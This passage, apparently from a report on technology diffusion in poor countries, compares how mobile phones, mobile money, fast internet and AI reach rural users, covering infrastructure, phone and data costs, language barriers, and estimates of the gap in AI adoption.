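Srinivasan and Burrell returned to the area in 2012 and carried out 80 interviews for *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists* (2015). They did not dispute Jensen's main result, but they argued that it depended on local conditions. Cooperatives and government-run societies had already lent fishermen money and organised auctions, which made them less dependent on particular buyers. The shape of the northern coast also allowed boats to land at different beaches. A fisherman who owes money to one buyer, or who can land safely at only one beach, can't easily take advantage of a better price elsewhere. They add that many projects around the world have since set up price information services, partly because of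 Jensen's findings.

Mobile money also spread quickly once phones were common. M-PESA, which the phone company Safaricom launched in Kenya in March 2007, lets people store money on a phone and send it by text message. Less than ten years later, at least one person in 96 percent of Kenyan households used it. Rural families had good reason to want it, because other ways of sending money home were expensive and sometimes risky, according to *Mobile Money, Smallholder Farmers, and Household Welfare in Kenya*.

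M-PESA still needed local agents, often shopkeepers, to handle customers' cash deposits and withdrawals. Kenya had 110,000 agents by 2016, compared with 2,700 cash machines. A shopkeeper who already has a counter and a cash box can become an agent at little cost, so the network could expand into places where a bank branch would lose money.

Suri and Jack compared households by how many mobile money agents had opened within a kilometre of them between 2008 and 2010. By 2014, households with more new agents nearby were consuming more and were less likely to be poor. Among households headed by women, those that gained six agents consumed about 18.5 percent more per person than those that gained none. Suri and Jack estimate that mobile money lifted 194,000 households, or 2 percent of all Kenyan households, out of extreme poverty. Many of the women who benefited moved from farming into business.

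Suri and Jack extrapolated the 194,000 figure from a fairly small sample. Their survey began with 3,000 households and ended with about 1,600, partly because they dropped Nairobi and partly because they lost track of people. The result also holds only if agents did not choose areas that were about to prosper anyway. Suri and Jack checked earlier data and found no sign that agents had done so. The survey also left out Kenya's sparsely populated far north, where finding agents would be hardest.

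*Mobile money, and the welfare of women and youths in fragile states* (Nanziri, Mwale and colleagues, 2026) found that household welfare gains in Mozambique came from actively using mobile money rather than from owning an account.

### The internet over phone networks

Most people in poor countries first went online through a phone. Companies could add internet service to masts they had already built for calls, so villages did not have to wait for a separate network of wires. But a mast needs a fast link to the rest of the world, which means cables along the sea floor and then overland from the coast.

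Africa got most of its fast undersea cables in the late 2000s and early 2010s. Telecoms companies paid for most of them, some with help from governments and development banks. The cables reached different countries at different times, and on land they connected only places along the existing cable network. Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, used these differences to compare connected and unconnected places in 12 countries before and after the undersea cables arrived.

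Employment rose in connected places, including among less educated workers, and so did average incomes. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the economists estimated that a person's chance of having a job rose by 4 percent or more. In some of the countries, more firms opened, and firms became more productive and exported more. *Access to Fast Internet Spurs Growth in Africa*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that employment shifted from small-scale farming to office, sales and professional work. People in skilled occupations gained the most.

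Hjort and Poulsen found little sign in most of their data that employers had simply moved jobs from unconnected places to connected ones. In one group of countries, though, they say such moves could explain part of the unusually large effect.

The cable study provides little evidence about villages far from a main cable, because those were the comparison group. Distance from the coast also mattered. Around 2019, a high-definition film took about an hour to download in Kenya and more than ten hours in neighbouring, landlocked Ethiopia. Hjort told the American Economic Association that very little traffic crosses the borders between African countries, although cables appear to link them on a map. Even with a modern mast, a village's internet can be no faster than the slowest part of its route to the coast.

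### Is AI more like electricity or the phone?

Four factors account for much of the difference in speed: the cost per user where people live far apart, whether a private company can make a profit, how much skill users need, and whether the technology pays for itself at once. AI's cost per user looks similar to the phone's, or even lower, because a chatbot company reaches new users over a network that someone else has built, and answering a question from a village takes no more computing than answering one from a city. This applies only where people already have a signal and a way to charge a device. Elsewhere, AI can't spread until those arrive.

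Companies are less certain to profit from AI in rural areas. A general chatbot can spread like the phone because a company can sell the same product everywhere. But each answer uses computing power, and a smallholder may not be able to pay much for it. Adapting a model to a small language or to local crops is closer to building a rural power line, since the company has to recover a fixed cost from few customers. Governments and charities will probably have to pay for much of that work, as governments did for rural power lines.

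Asking an AI a question takes little skill, especially when the user can speak instead of typing, but judging the answer can take much more. Advanced uses of AI may therefore favor skilled workers, who got a disproportionate share of the office jobs that came with fast internet.

Whether AI helps people right away depends on what else they lack. Kerala's fishermen already had boats, fuel and other markets within reach, so information alone raised their income. The Kenyan farmer's chatbot diagnosed armyworm, but she couldn't afford the spray. Her situation is closer to that of the newly connected households that had power but few appliances, and it is probably more common in poor farming areas than the fishermen's.

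| What sets rural speed | Grid electricity | Mobile phone | Which AI resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per user where people live far apart | High: about three customers per mile of line in the US, and at least $739 per home in Kenya | Low: everyone in range shares a mast | The phone, where people already have a signal and a way to charge a device |
| Whether a private company can profit | Rarely, without public loans or grants | Usually, except in very empty areas | The phone for general chatbots, electricity for small languages and local advice |
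| Skill the user needs | Little for lighting, more for machinery | Little | The phone for simple questions, electricity for changing how people work |
| Whether it pays at once | Not in small Kenyan or Indian villages | Yes for Kerala's fishermen, in under two months | Electricity, unless information is the only thing the user lacks |

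## What does AI need where power and connections are weak?

When the Kenyan farmer asks a chat app about her maize, she records a few seconds of Kikuyu and photographs a leaf. Her phone compresses both and sends them by radio to a mast. From there they travel overland to the coast and along an undersea cable to a data centre, usually in another country. One program turns her speech into text, an AI model writes an answer, and another program turns the answer into speech, which returns by the same route. This can all take a few seconds.

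A farmer who wants to ask an AI model for advice needs electricity, a suitable phone, a signal, money for data, a language the model handles well, enough skill to ask a useful question and enough trust to act on the answer. If any of these is missing, the request fails. She doesn't need a data centre in her own country. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent of the world's data-centre capacity in June 2025, but that countries can easily use computing power located elsewhere.

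### Electricity

About 655 million people have no electricity, according to the World Bank (2026). More than 560 million of them live in sub-Saharan Africa, nearly half of the region's population. Access worldwide has stalled at 92 percent. According to pv Europe's *UN report*, a news summary of the same data, the rural situation is worse still, and electrification in sub-Saharan Africa would have to go three times as fast to reach everyone by 2030.

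A phone needs very little power. A typical smartphone battery holds less than 20 watt-hours, so charging it every day takes about half a kilowatt-hour a month, compared with the roughly 11 kilowatt-hours a month that newly connected Kenyan households used. A small solar panel or a shop that charges phones for a fee is enough. That is how so many households in western Kenya had phones without a grid connection.

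Weak power still limits how much people use their phones. In *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, rural Ethiopians who were already online ranked battery drain as the third-biggest obstacle to using the internet more. Mobile masts also need constant power. Where there is no grid, operators have to run them on diesel or on solar panels and batteries, and when that supply fails, everyone in range loses service.

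### The phone

The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 84 percent of people aged ten and over worldwide own a mobile phone, but only 57 percent in low-income countries do. Many of those phones can't run a chat app. TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* reports that 24 percent of people in Africa owned a smartphone in 2024, compared with 56 percent worldwide. GSMA found that 60 percent of mobile internet users in sub-Saharan Africa were using an older 3G smartphone or a feature phone, a simple handset with limited internet access.

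The cheapest internet-capable phone cost about $54 in the median low- or middle-income country in 2024. That was 16 percent of average monthly income, but 48 percent for the poorest fifth and 87 percent for the poorest fifth in sub-Saharan Africa. It was 23 percent of the average woman's monthly income and 12 percent of the average man's.

By the end of 2025 phones had become slightly more affordable, at 44 percent of monthly income for the poorest fifth and 76 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. But GSMA reported in September 2026 that the price of memory chips more than doubled between the third quarter of 2025 and early 2026, then rose another 80 to 90 percent in the second quarter. Together those increases make memory at least 3.6 times as expensive. GSMA attributes them to demand from AI data centres, so the AI boom is raising the price of the phones poor people would need to use AI.

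Before the increase, GSMA estimated that a $30 phone could be affordable for almost 1.6 billion people who have a signal but are not online, and a $20 phone for about 2.2 billion. In March 2026 it announced trials of a $40 4G smartphone in six African countries, including Nigeria and Ethiopia. TechAfrica News (2026) noted at the time that memory prices were an obstacle, and by September GSMA considered both the $30 and $20 phones out of reach. GSMA is the mobile operators' trade body, and operators profit when more people own phones, so it has a motive to stress handset prices over gaps in its members' networks. But the price figures come from market data, and the income comparison is simple arithmetic.

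### Coverage gap and usage gap

According to GSMA, more than 3.4 billion people were not using mobile internet at the end of 2025. Of these, 3.1 billion lived within range of mobile broadband, meaning a 3G signal or better, and this group is called the usage gap. The other 300 million or so lived out of range and make up the coverage gap.

GSMA counts people as users only if they go online with their own device. Another 710 million people used someone else's phone in 2024, and most of them fall inside the usage gap. This is one reason ITU's count of people offline is much lower than GSMA's, at 2 billion in 2026. GSMA also counts people of all ages, including small children. In sub-Saharan Africa, 25 percent of the population used mobile internet in 2024, compared with 42 percent of adults.

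The coverage figures are probably too high, because they rely partly on what operators report. A village can be mapped as covered even if its phones work only outdoors. Rural networks also depend on low radio frequencies, which travel far but carry less data. GSMA's *Spectrum and Rural Connectivity* (2026) names poor network quality as a main barrier to greater use in rural areas.

In Africa, the usage gap grew because mobile coverage spread faster than phones. Between 2015 and 2024, the coverage gap shrank from 41 to 9 percent of the population, while the usage gap widened by nearly 20 percentage points, to 64 percent. In November 2026, GSMA's *Africa's Digital Progress Accelerates* again put the usage gap at 64 percent, with 92 percent of Africans in range and 28 percent online with their own device.

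Rural areas lag behind cities in both power and connections. According to ITU, 82 percent of urban people worldwide use the internet, compared with 63 percent of rural people. In low- and middle-income countries, rural adults were 25 percent less likely than urban adults to use mobile internet in 2024, and in sub-Saharan Africa they were 48 percent less likely.

GSMA's survey of about 1,000 Nigerian adults in 2024 shows where people drop out:

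| Share of adults who… | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| own a mobile phone | 95% | 90% |
| know that mobile internet exists | 96% | 78% |
| own a phone that can go online | 73% | 39% |
| use mobile internet | 61% | 28% |
| use it every day | 53% | 23% |
| do three or more things with it every day | 38% | 8% |

Rural Nigerians are almost as likely as urban Nigerians to own a phone, but urban Nigerians are nearly five times as likely to use the internet in several ways every day. The largest drop among rural Nigerians, 39 percentage points, is between the share who know about the internet and the share who own a phone that can connect to it. With about 500 people in each group, the percentages could be off by around four points, which is too little to change that pattern.

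### What a question costs in data

ITU puts the median price of a mobile data plan at 1.2 percent of average income worldwide and 6.1 percent in the least developed countries, and considers 2 percent affordable. Mahler and colleagues find that in low-income countries, 5 GB of mobile data costs more than 15 percent of an average person's total budget. The figures are not directly comparable, because the two groups of countries only partly overlap and ITU divides by national income per person, which is well above what households have to spend. The budget share is closer to what a farmer would notice. Food takes about 60 percent of household budgets in low-income countries, so 5 GB would use up more than a third of what remains.

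These prices allow a rough estimate of what an AI query costs. If a farmer has $2 a day, or $60 a month, and 5 GB of data costs 15 percent of that, she pays $9, or 0.18 cents per megabyte. The sizes below assume ordinary compression, with speech at 16 kilobits a second. The price of a phone call is also an assumption.

| What she does | Data | Cost | Share of a day's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types a question and reads the answer | 0.05 MB | 0.01 cents | less than 0.01% |
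| Sends a 30-second voice question and hears a one-minute answer | 0.2 MB | 0.04 cents | 0.02% |
| Sends a photograph of a leaf | 2 MB | 0.4 cents | 0.2% |
| Downloads a chat app | 100 MB | 18 cents | 9% |
| Makes a three-minute ordinary phone call at 2 cents a minute | none | 6 cents | 3% |

The voice question uses about four times as much data as the text question, but both cost almost nothing. Ten voice questions a day would use only 60 MB a month. Small daily bundles usually cost more per megabyte than monthly ones, but even at ten times the price, the voice question would cost less than half a cent.

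The price of data probably matters less for AI than for the rest of the internet, where a few videos can use up a week's allowance. It matters more for downloading the app and for having any credit when a crop gets sick. This fits the GSMA survey, in which the handset is the main cost complaint among people who know about mobile internet but don't use it, and data becomes the more pressing cost only after they are online.

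### Language

Language models learn a language mostly from text written in it. Mahler and colleagues report that English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses and an even more disproportionate share of the high-quality text that companies use to train leading models. Other languages of rich countries also have large datasets, but languages spoken mainly in poorer countries have far less text. The World Bank economists conclude that models often lack the accuracy and nuance to be useful in those languages.

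Kikuyu has millions of speakers, but they use it much more in conversation than on the web. A model may therefore have plenty of English training data on armyworm and still misinterpret the farmer's word for it. To help her, the system has to recognise her speech, interpret her words, produce correct advice and give a spoken reply that she can understand, and each step can fail separately. If each step worked nine times in ten and failures were independent, all four would work for only about two questions in three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.66). A developer who tests only the model, and only in English, would miss most of these failures.

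Languages with little written text available are also more expensive to serve. A model splits text into short pieces called tokens, and the same sentence can take far more tokens in a language that was rare in its training data. Processing more tokens takes more computing, and many companies charge by the token.

Larger models and more speech recordings are narrowing the gap for languages with tens of millions of speakers, such as Swahili. Small languages and local dialects benefit less because there are fewer recordings and less text to train on. A farmer who also speaks Swahili or English can use that instead, but she then has to ask about her crop in her second language.

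### Skill and trust

Mahler and colleagues report that fewer than 5 percent of people in low-income countries used basic online services such as email, web search or online payments in 2023. A farmer can speak to a chatbot without using these services or knowing how to read, but she still has to notice when its advice has problems, such as recommending a pesticide that local shops don't sell.

Among rural people who know about mobile internet but don't use it, the main barrier varies by country. In the GSMA survey, they named affordability as the most important barrier in 7 of 15 countries, including Kenya and Ethiopia, and literacy and digital skills in another 7, including India, Nigeria and Pakistan. In the Philippines, they named safety. Some of these rankings rest on as few as 35 people, so they are more reliable as a group than for any one country. But they suggest that a cheaper phone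 would do less to get people online in rural India than in rural Kenya.

People grow more distrustful of the internet as they use it. Among people already online, urban users in the GSMA survey ranked safety and security as the biggest barrier to using the internet more, and rural users ranked it second, mostly because of scams and fears about their personal information. An AI service that phones a farmer from an unknown number, in a synthetic voice, and recommends that she buy something will seem much like a scam. She also can't easily test advice to buy a spray, because she will have paid for it by the time it fails.

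### Calls and text messages

Developers have several ways to work around a weak connection, and which one helps depends on what a person lacks. Of the people who had mobile broadband coverage but did not use mobile internet in 2024, about 1 billion owned a phone and about 2 billion did not. Of the 300 million people without broadband coverage, about 170 million had no mobile network at all, while the other 130 million could still call and text over an older 2G network.

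A voice service lets anyone with a basic phone use AI. The farmer dials a number, and the phone network carries her voice to a computer that does the work of a chat app. She doesn't need an internet connection, a smartphone or the ability to read. But a call costs much more than a voice message sent over the internet, about 170 times as much in the example above. The poorest users would therefore pay the most per question unless someone else pays. Services can cover this cost by asking callers to ring once and hang up, then calling them back.

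A caller can't send a photograph, which is a serious drawback when she is asking about spots on a leaf and has to describe them instead. The telephone line also cuts off the high and low frequencies of her voice, which makes speech recognition harder. She can't read the answer later unless the service texts it to her.

Text messages are cheap to send but very short. One message holds 160 characters in the Latin alphabet, or 70 in scripts such as Amharic's, so a 600-character answer needs four messages in English and nine in Amharic. Text works well for sending a price, a weather warning or a dose, but badly for a diagnosis that depends on several questions.

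### Messaging apps

Many AI services for poor users run inside a messaging app such as WhatsApp. A farmer adds the service as a contact and sends it text, voice recordings or photographs. She has no new app to download and little to learn, since 83 to 89 percent of mobile internet users in GSMA's survey countries already used messaging and similar services. If the signal drops, the app stores her message and sends it when the signal returns, so she can record a question in the field and get the answer once she is back in range.

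The user still needs an internet-capable phone, and she usually can't have a live conversation in which she could interrupt or correct the model. The developer pays for the computing and often pays the messaging company too. The messaging company can also change its prices or its rules on chatbots, and a small charity has no power to stop it.

### A human go-between

A person with a smartphone, such as a farm adviser, health worker, shopkeeper or literate relative, can ask an AI questions for people without one. The group then needs only one phone and one person who can use it. A go-between who knows the area can also see the field, notice implausible answers and explain good ones in terms that a neighbour will trust.

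When farmers use AI through an adviser, the adviser's time limits how often they can use it. Kenya has one adviser for about 5,000 farmers, so an adviser who saw 20 farmers on each of 250 working days would speak to each farmer once a year. An app that halved the length of each conversation would allow two a year, which is still not much help against a pest that can strip a field in a couple of weeks. Shopkeepers could reach many more people, as they did with mobile money, but those who sell pesticide have a reason to favor recommendations to use it. Farmers also lose privacy when they ask through someone else, which matters more for questions about health or debt than for questions about maize.

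### Models that run on the phone

Small AI can run on a device without a network connection, so once the model is installed, asking it a question uses no data. According to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026), farmers can identify crop pests from photos taken on basic smartphones, and handheld devices can support tuberculosis screening without constant broadband.

Memory sets the main limit. A model consists of numbers called parameters, and the phone has to hold them in working memory while it runs:

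memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A language model with 4 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs 4 billion × 4 / 8 = 2 billion bytes, or about 2 GB of memory. Developers usually train models at 16 bits per parameter and then round the numbers off. Rounding to 4 bits leaves each parameter only 16 possible values, which reduces accuracy somewhat but cuts the memory needed to a quarter.

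| Model | Parameters | Bits each | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for leaf photographs | 5 million | 8 | 5 MB |
| Very small language model | 1 billion | 4 | 0.5 GB |
| Small language model | 4 billion | 4 | 2 GB |
| The same model, not rounded | 4 billion | 16 | 8 GB |
| Mid-sized language model | 70 billion | 4 | 35 GB |

The cheapest phones often have only about 2 GB of memory, and the operating system and other apps use much of it. The 4-billion-parameter model won't fit, though the 1-billion-parameter one might. Rising memory prices make this worse, because a manufacturer trying to keep a phone cheap will be tempted to put less memory in it.

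The phone is also slow, because it has to read essentially all of the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. If it can read 5 GB a second, a 2 GB model produces at most 2.5 tokens a second, and an answer of 200 tokens (around 150 English words) takes at least 80 seconds. The same answer takes longer in a language that splits into more tokens, and generating it drains the phone's battery.

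Mobile subscriptions in low-income countries use an average of 3.4 GB of data a month, according to ITU, so downloading a 2 GB model would take about 60% of a month's data. At the prices above, the download would cost the farmer $3.60, nearly two days' income, and each new version would cost the same again. A shop or an adviser could instead copy the model onto her phone from a memory card.

A model of a few billion parameters stores far fewer facts than a leading chatbot, makes more mistakes and is usually weakest in the languages where its users most need it. A leaf-disease classifier is small enough to run on nearly any smartphone, but it can only choose from the diseases on its list, so it may label an unfamiliar disease as the nearest match. The most practical design for a village is probably to classify the photograph on the phone and send a short question to a larger model when there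 is a signal.

### Satellite internet

A satellite internet dish exchanges data with satellites overhead, which relay it to a ground station with a fast connection. The dish works without masts or cables nearby and can be fast enough for any chatbot, so users lose almost none of the AI's ability. The obstacles are money and power. If the equipment costs $300 and the service $30 a month, the total over three years averages about $38 a month, well over half the income of a farmer on $2 a day. If 50 households share the dish, each pays less than a dollar a month. A dish that draws 50 watts around the clock uses 36 kilowatt-hours a month, about three times as much as a newly connected Kenyan household uses. An off-grid village would also need solar panels and batteries to run it. A school, clinic or shop is a more likely buyer than a family.

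Some satellites can also connect directly to ordinary phones, as a mast does. The phone's owner needs no extra equipment but does need a clear view of the sky. Everyone in a large area shares a small amount of capacity, so the service suits short texts better than photographs or live speech.

Satellites are the best prospect for connecting the 170 million people with no mobile network, many of them in places with too few people for a mast to pay for itself. They do little for the 3.1 billion people who live within range of a mast but don't use mobile internet, most of whom don't own a phone that can go online.

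## How much is AI used in poor and rural places today?

There is no census of AI users, so researchers estimate their number from signals that computers send, visits to websites, conversations with one company's chatbot, and surveys of firms. Depending on the measure, richer places use AI 1.7 to 36 times as much as poorer ones. The measures count different things and cover very different sets of poor places.

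### Microsoft's device data

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used any generative AI product during a given period. The first three rows below come from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last comes from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the September 2026 edition. "Global North" and "Global South" roughly mean rich and developing countries.

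| Period | Global North | Global South | World | Gap (percentage points) | North relative to South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 times |
| July–December 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 times |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 times |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 times |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide. The gap has grown in percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups has hardly changed, because use grew by 26 percent in the North and 24 percent in the South over the whole period. When two groups grow at the same percentage rate from different starting points, the gap between them widens every year. Two S-curves follow this pattern while both are still far below their ceilings.

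The world average in the table implies that about four-fifths of working-age people live in the South. Roughly two-thirds of the world's AI users must therefore live there, despite its lower rate of use.

The Southern average combines countries with very different rates of AI use. South Africa reached 23.1 percent in early 2026, according to IT-Online, a South African news site. The Thai news service RYT9 (2026) reported 13.4 percent for Thailand by mid-2026. Some of the least developed countries in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia were below 10 percent in 2025, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*.

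Microsoft bases these numbers on anonymous usage data from its own software, which it adjusts for the kinds of devices people have, internet access and population. The adjustments matter most in poor countries. In a hypothetical country where 30 percent of adults are online, 20 percent of the computers Microsoft can observe might contact an AI service. If phone users were as likely to use AI as computer users, 6 percent of adults would be using it. But if nine in ten people online had only a phone and were half as likely to use AI, the true figure would be 3.3 percent. Microsoft has to infer how many of those phone users use AI, so its estimates are probably much less reliable for Malawi than for Norway.

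Much of the gap in AI use between North and South comes from differences in internet access and digital skills. By Microsoft's figures, 90.1 percent of people in the North use the internet, compared with 65.7 percent in the South, and 70.1 percent have basic digital skills, compared with 48.2 percent. If everyone who uses AI has those skills, then in early 2026 AI had reached 39 percent of digitally skilled people in the North and 32 percent in the South, a much smaller gap than the one between the overall rates of 27.5 and 15.4 percent. Some of this result comes from the method, though, because Microsoft uses internet access to calculate AI use.

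### Visits to ChatGPT

World Bank economists measure AI use by website traffic. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, more than 70 percent of its traffic came from the United States. Within six months, half came from middle-income countries.

In April 2025, internet users in high-income countries were about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries. Nearly 25 percent of internet users in the richest group of countries used it, but only 0.7 percent of those in the poorest. Middle-income countries came in between, at 5.8 percent for the upper-middle group and 4.7 percent for the lower-middle one.

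Because these are shares of internet users, the gap between whole populations is even wider. If a quarter of people in a low-income country are online, as with mobile internet in sub-Saharan Africa, then 0.7 percent of internet users is fewer than one person in 500. In rich countries the same calculation gives more than one in five.

Microsoft's figures are close to the ChatGPT figures for rich countries but much higher for the rest. In rich countries, 25 percent of internet users use ChatGPT. With 90 percent of people online, that is about 22 percent of the population, almost the same as Microsoft's 22.9 percent for the Global North in early 2025. For middle-income countries, the ChatGPT figures come to 3 or 4 percent of the population, while Microsoft's figure for the Global South is 13.1 percent.

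China probably accounts for a good part of the difference, since OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there and people use Chinese chatbots. Website traffic also misses people who use ChatGPT only through its phone app, and phones are the main way to get online in most poor countries. Microsoft's adjustments may also make its estimates too high. There isn't enough evidence to say how much each factor contributes, so a figure for AI use in a middle-income country could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

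### Conversations with Claude

For *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), Appel, McCrory and colleagues analysed a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and divided each country's share of use by its share of the world's working-age people. Nigeria scored 0.2, meaning its share of use was one-fifth of its share of working-age people. India scored 0.27 and Indonesia 0.36, while Singapore scored 4.57 and Israel, the highest, 7.

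The index shows how concentrated use is but not whether it is growing, because a country's score rises only if its share of use does. It also counts conversations rather than people, so one programmer in Lagos who uses Claude all day counts for as much as dozens of occasional users. It covers only one company's product, which programmers favour (36 percent of the conversations were about computing and mathematics), and it has no data for China.

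### What firms report

In the World Bank's 2026 survey, about 20 percent of firms in six developing countries (India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand) said they used chatbots, compared with 34 percent in the United States. For AI agents or automation, the figures were 10 and 24 percent. The gap is proportionally wider for the more demanding use, as one would expect if firms try AI quickly but reorganise around it slowly.

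The survey asked firms directly, so its results don't depend on guesses about what phone users do. But it left out farms, as well as the informal and very small businesses where most people in these countries work. Several samples are also small, with around 360 firms each in Jordan, Kenya and Thailand, so a result of 20 percent in one of those countries could be off by four points or more.

| Measure | Richer group | Poorer group | Ratio |
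|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using chatbots, 2026 | United States, 34% | Six middle-income countries, 20% | 1.7 |
| People using any generative AI, April–June 2026 | Global North, 28.8% | Global South, 16.2% | 1.8 |
| Firms using agents or automation, 2026 | United States, 24% | Six middle-income countries, 10% | 2.4 |
| Claude use relative to population, 2025 | Singapore, 4.57 | Nigeria, 0.2 | 23 |
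| Internet users on ChatGPT, April 2025 | High-income countries, 25% | Low-income countries, 0.7% | 36 |

None of the six surveyed countries is in the World Bank's low-income group, and most people in the Global South live in middle-income countries too. The ChatGPT figure is the only one in the table that isolates the poorest countries, where power and phones are scarcest. It is also the oldest, and a ratio of such small numbers can change quickly. Still, for low-connectivity economies, it deserves more weight than the reassuring ratios at the top of the table.

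### Villages and cities

The United States has the most detailed rural figures. In early 2026, the share of working-age people using AI averaged 32.9 percent in metropolitan counties, 21.7 percent in counties with smaller cities and 16.2 percent in rural counties, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*. The *AI Diffusion US Technical Report* (2026) defines a rural county as one that is outside a metropolitan area and has an urban population below 5,000.

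Rural Americans use AI about as much as people in the Global South, where the rate was 15.4 percent in the same quarter, and less than South Africans. Nearly all rural Americans have electricity, and most have a smartphone and some kind of internet service, so the lack of these things, which limits AI use in a Kenyan village, can't explain most of the difference.

Some of the gap in AI use seems to come from who lives in each place. Counties with a larger share of 18- to 24-year-olds had a usage rate of 28.6 percent, compared with 20.3 percent elsewhere, and Microsoft links this to colleges and universities. Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026) points to trust, reporting that more than half of urban Americans but fewer than 40 percent of rural Americans said AI was likely to act in the public interest. However, people who use a tool tend to trust it more, so low trust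 may partly result from low use.

The county figures are partly estimated by a model, because Microsoft observes few devices in a small county and internet addresses often give the wrong location. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (2026) fills the gaps with information from neighbouring counties and data on each county's population. The estimate for any one rural county is therefore rather uncertain, and the method would tend to hide a village with unusually high or low AI use. The twofold difference between city and countryside is more trustworthy because it averages over many counties.

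Elsewhere, Microsoft's series has only one number per country, so it can't be used to compare AI use in villages and cities within China, India, South Africa or the countries of the European Union. Neither can the ChatGPT figures or Anthropic's index. For the EU countries, *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) cites earlier research that found rural regions lagging across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes most EU members.

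In poor countries, rural adults are 25 percent less likely than urban adults to use mobile internet. If internet users in both places were equally likely to use AI, rural AI use would also be 25 percent lower. The actual gap is probably at least about that large, because rural users do less online and tend to have older phones.

The urban-rural gap in AI use is probably wider in Nigeria. Urban adults there are about twice as likely as rural ones to use mobile internet, but nearly five times as likely to do several things online every day. If AI appeals mainly to these heavier users, the gap in AI use could also be nearly fivefold.

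Perhaps about 1.3 percent of rural Nigerian adults, or fewer, used ChatGPT in 2025. This is a guess that applies the average for lower-middle-income countries, 4.7 percent of internet users, to the 28 percent of rural Nigerian adults who were online. A survey of rural Nigerians could replace it within weeks.

### Does income explain who uses AI?

Anthropic reported in January 2026 that income explains much of the difference in Claude use between countries. Across 114 countries, 1 percent higher income per person goes with about 0.7 percent higher Claude use per person. A country twice as rich as another would therefore use Claude about 60 percent more per person, and a country ten times as rich would use it about five times as much.

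Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, disputes that income predicts AI use well in middle-income countries. Using Anthropic's own data, Strauss split the countries into three groups of 38 by income. Among the poorest countries, 1 percent higher income goes with 0.76 percent higher Claude use. The figure is 0.44 percent for the middle group and 0.63 percent for the richest. In the middle group, a country twice as rich would use Claude only about 36 percent more.

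Strauss concludes that middle-income countries are already using AI "beyond what their income predicts" and needn't wait to get richer. The first claim doesn't follow from the slopes. A flatter line within the middle group means that income is a poor predictor of the difference in AI use between countries such as Brazil and Poland. Showing that both use more AI than their income predicts would require comparing their levels of use with the line fitted to the whole world.

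The flatter slope is also uncertain. A slope is harder to estimate within each group because the group covers a narrower range of incomes than the whole sample. When Strauss allowed the relationship to vary between groups, the plausible range for the worldwide figure widened from 0.61–0.77 to 0.33–0.74, which still includes Anthropic's 0.7.

Strauss stresses that middle-income countries are home to much of the world's population. But this classification puts India and Indonesia in the poorest group, and China isn't in the data, so the finding doesn't cover the three most populous developing countries.

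Strauss has better evidence for the claim that something other than income matters. Israel uses Claude about three times as much as its income predicts, while the rich Gulf states use it less than expected. Language may be one reason. Microsoft's researchers found that use is lower where people mainly speak languages with little online text, such as Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Daepp and Slaughter estimate the shortfall in such countries at 20 percent.

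Recent growth in South Korea points the same way. AI use there rose from 30.7 percent in late 2025 to 40.6 percent by mid-2026, far too fast for changes in income to explain. Microsoft notes that the earlier surge followed the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than previous models. Language doesn't explain all of the growth, since government policy and popular new features probably helped too, as Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* acknowledges. Korean also has plenty of online text to train on, unlike Kikuyu.

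Strauss and Anthropic agree that income and AI use are closely linked in the poorest countries, but neither has shown that income itself is the cause. Richer countries also have more electricity, smartphones and office jobs, and comparing countries at one point in time can't separate the effects of these from the effect of income.

### Do poor countries use less AI than their jobs would allow?

World Bank economists argue that poor countries' smaller share of desk workers explains only a small part of why they use less AI. They find that exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, is about three times as high in rich countries as in poor ones, while ChatGPT use is 36 times as high. If use were proportional to exposure, about 8 percent of internet users in low-income countries would have used ChatGPT in April 2025, roughly twelve times the actual 0.7 percent.

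*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Two AI models rated 18,796 task descriptions from a US government database on how much of each task an AI agent could take over, and the study weighted the ratings by the jobs people hold in 146 countries. By this measure, an agent could do a substantial part of 48.7 percent of the work in high-income countries, 31.0 percent in middle-income countries and 22.5 percent in low-income countries. Poorer countries have more farm, craft and manual jobs, which an agent without a body can't do.

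Researchers pre-registered a prediction that middle-income countries use AI less than their jobs would allow, but the data did not support it. Across 101 countries, the share of work that AI agents could take over and the actual use of Claude had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The shortfall in middle-income countries was not significantly larger than in rich ones (p = 0.270, so a difference like that would often arise by chance). The researchers conclude that AI use follows the amount of work agents could take over rather than lagging behind it.

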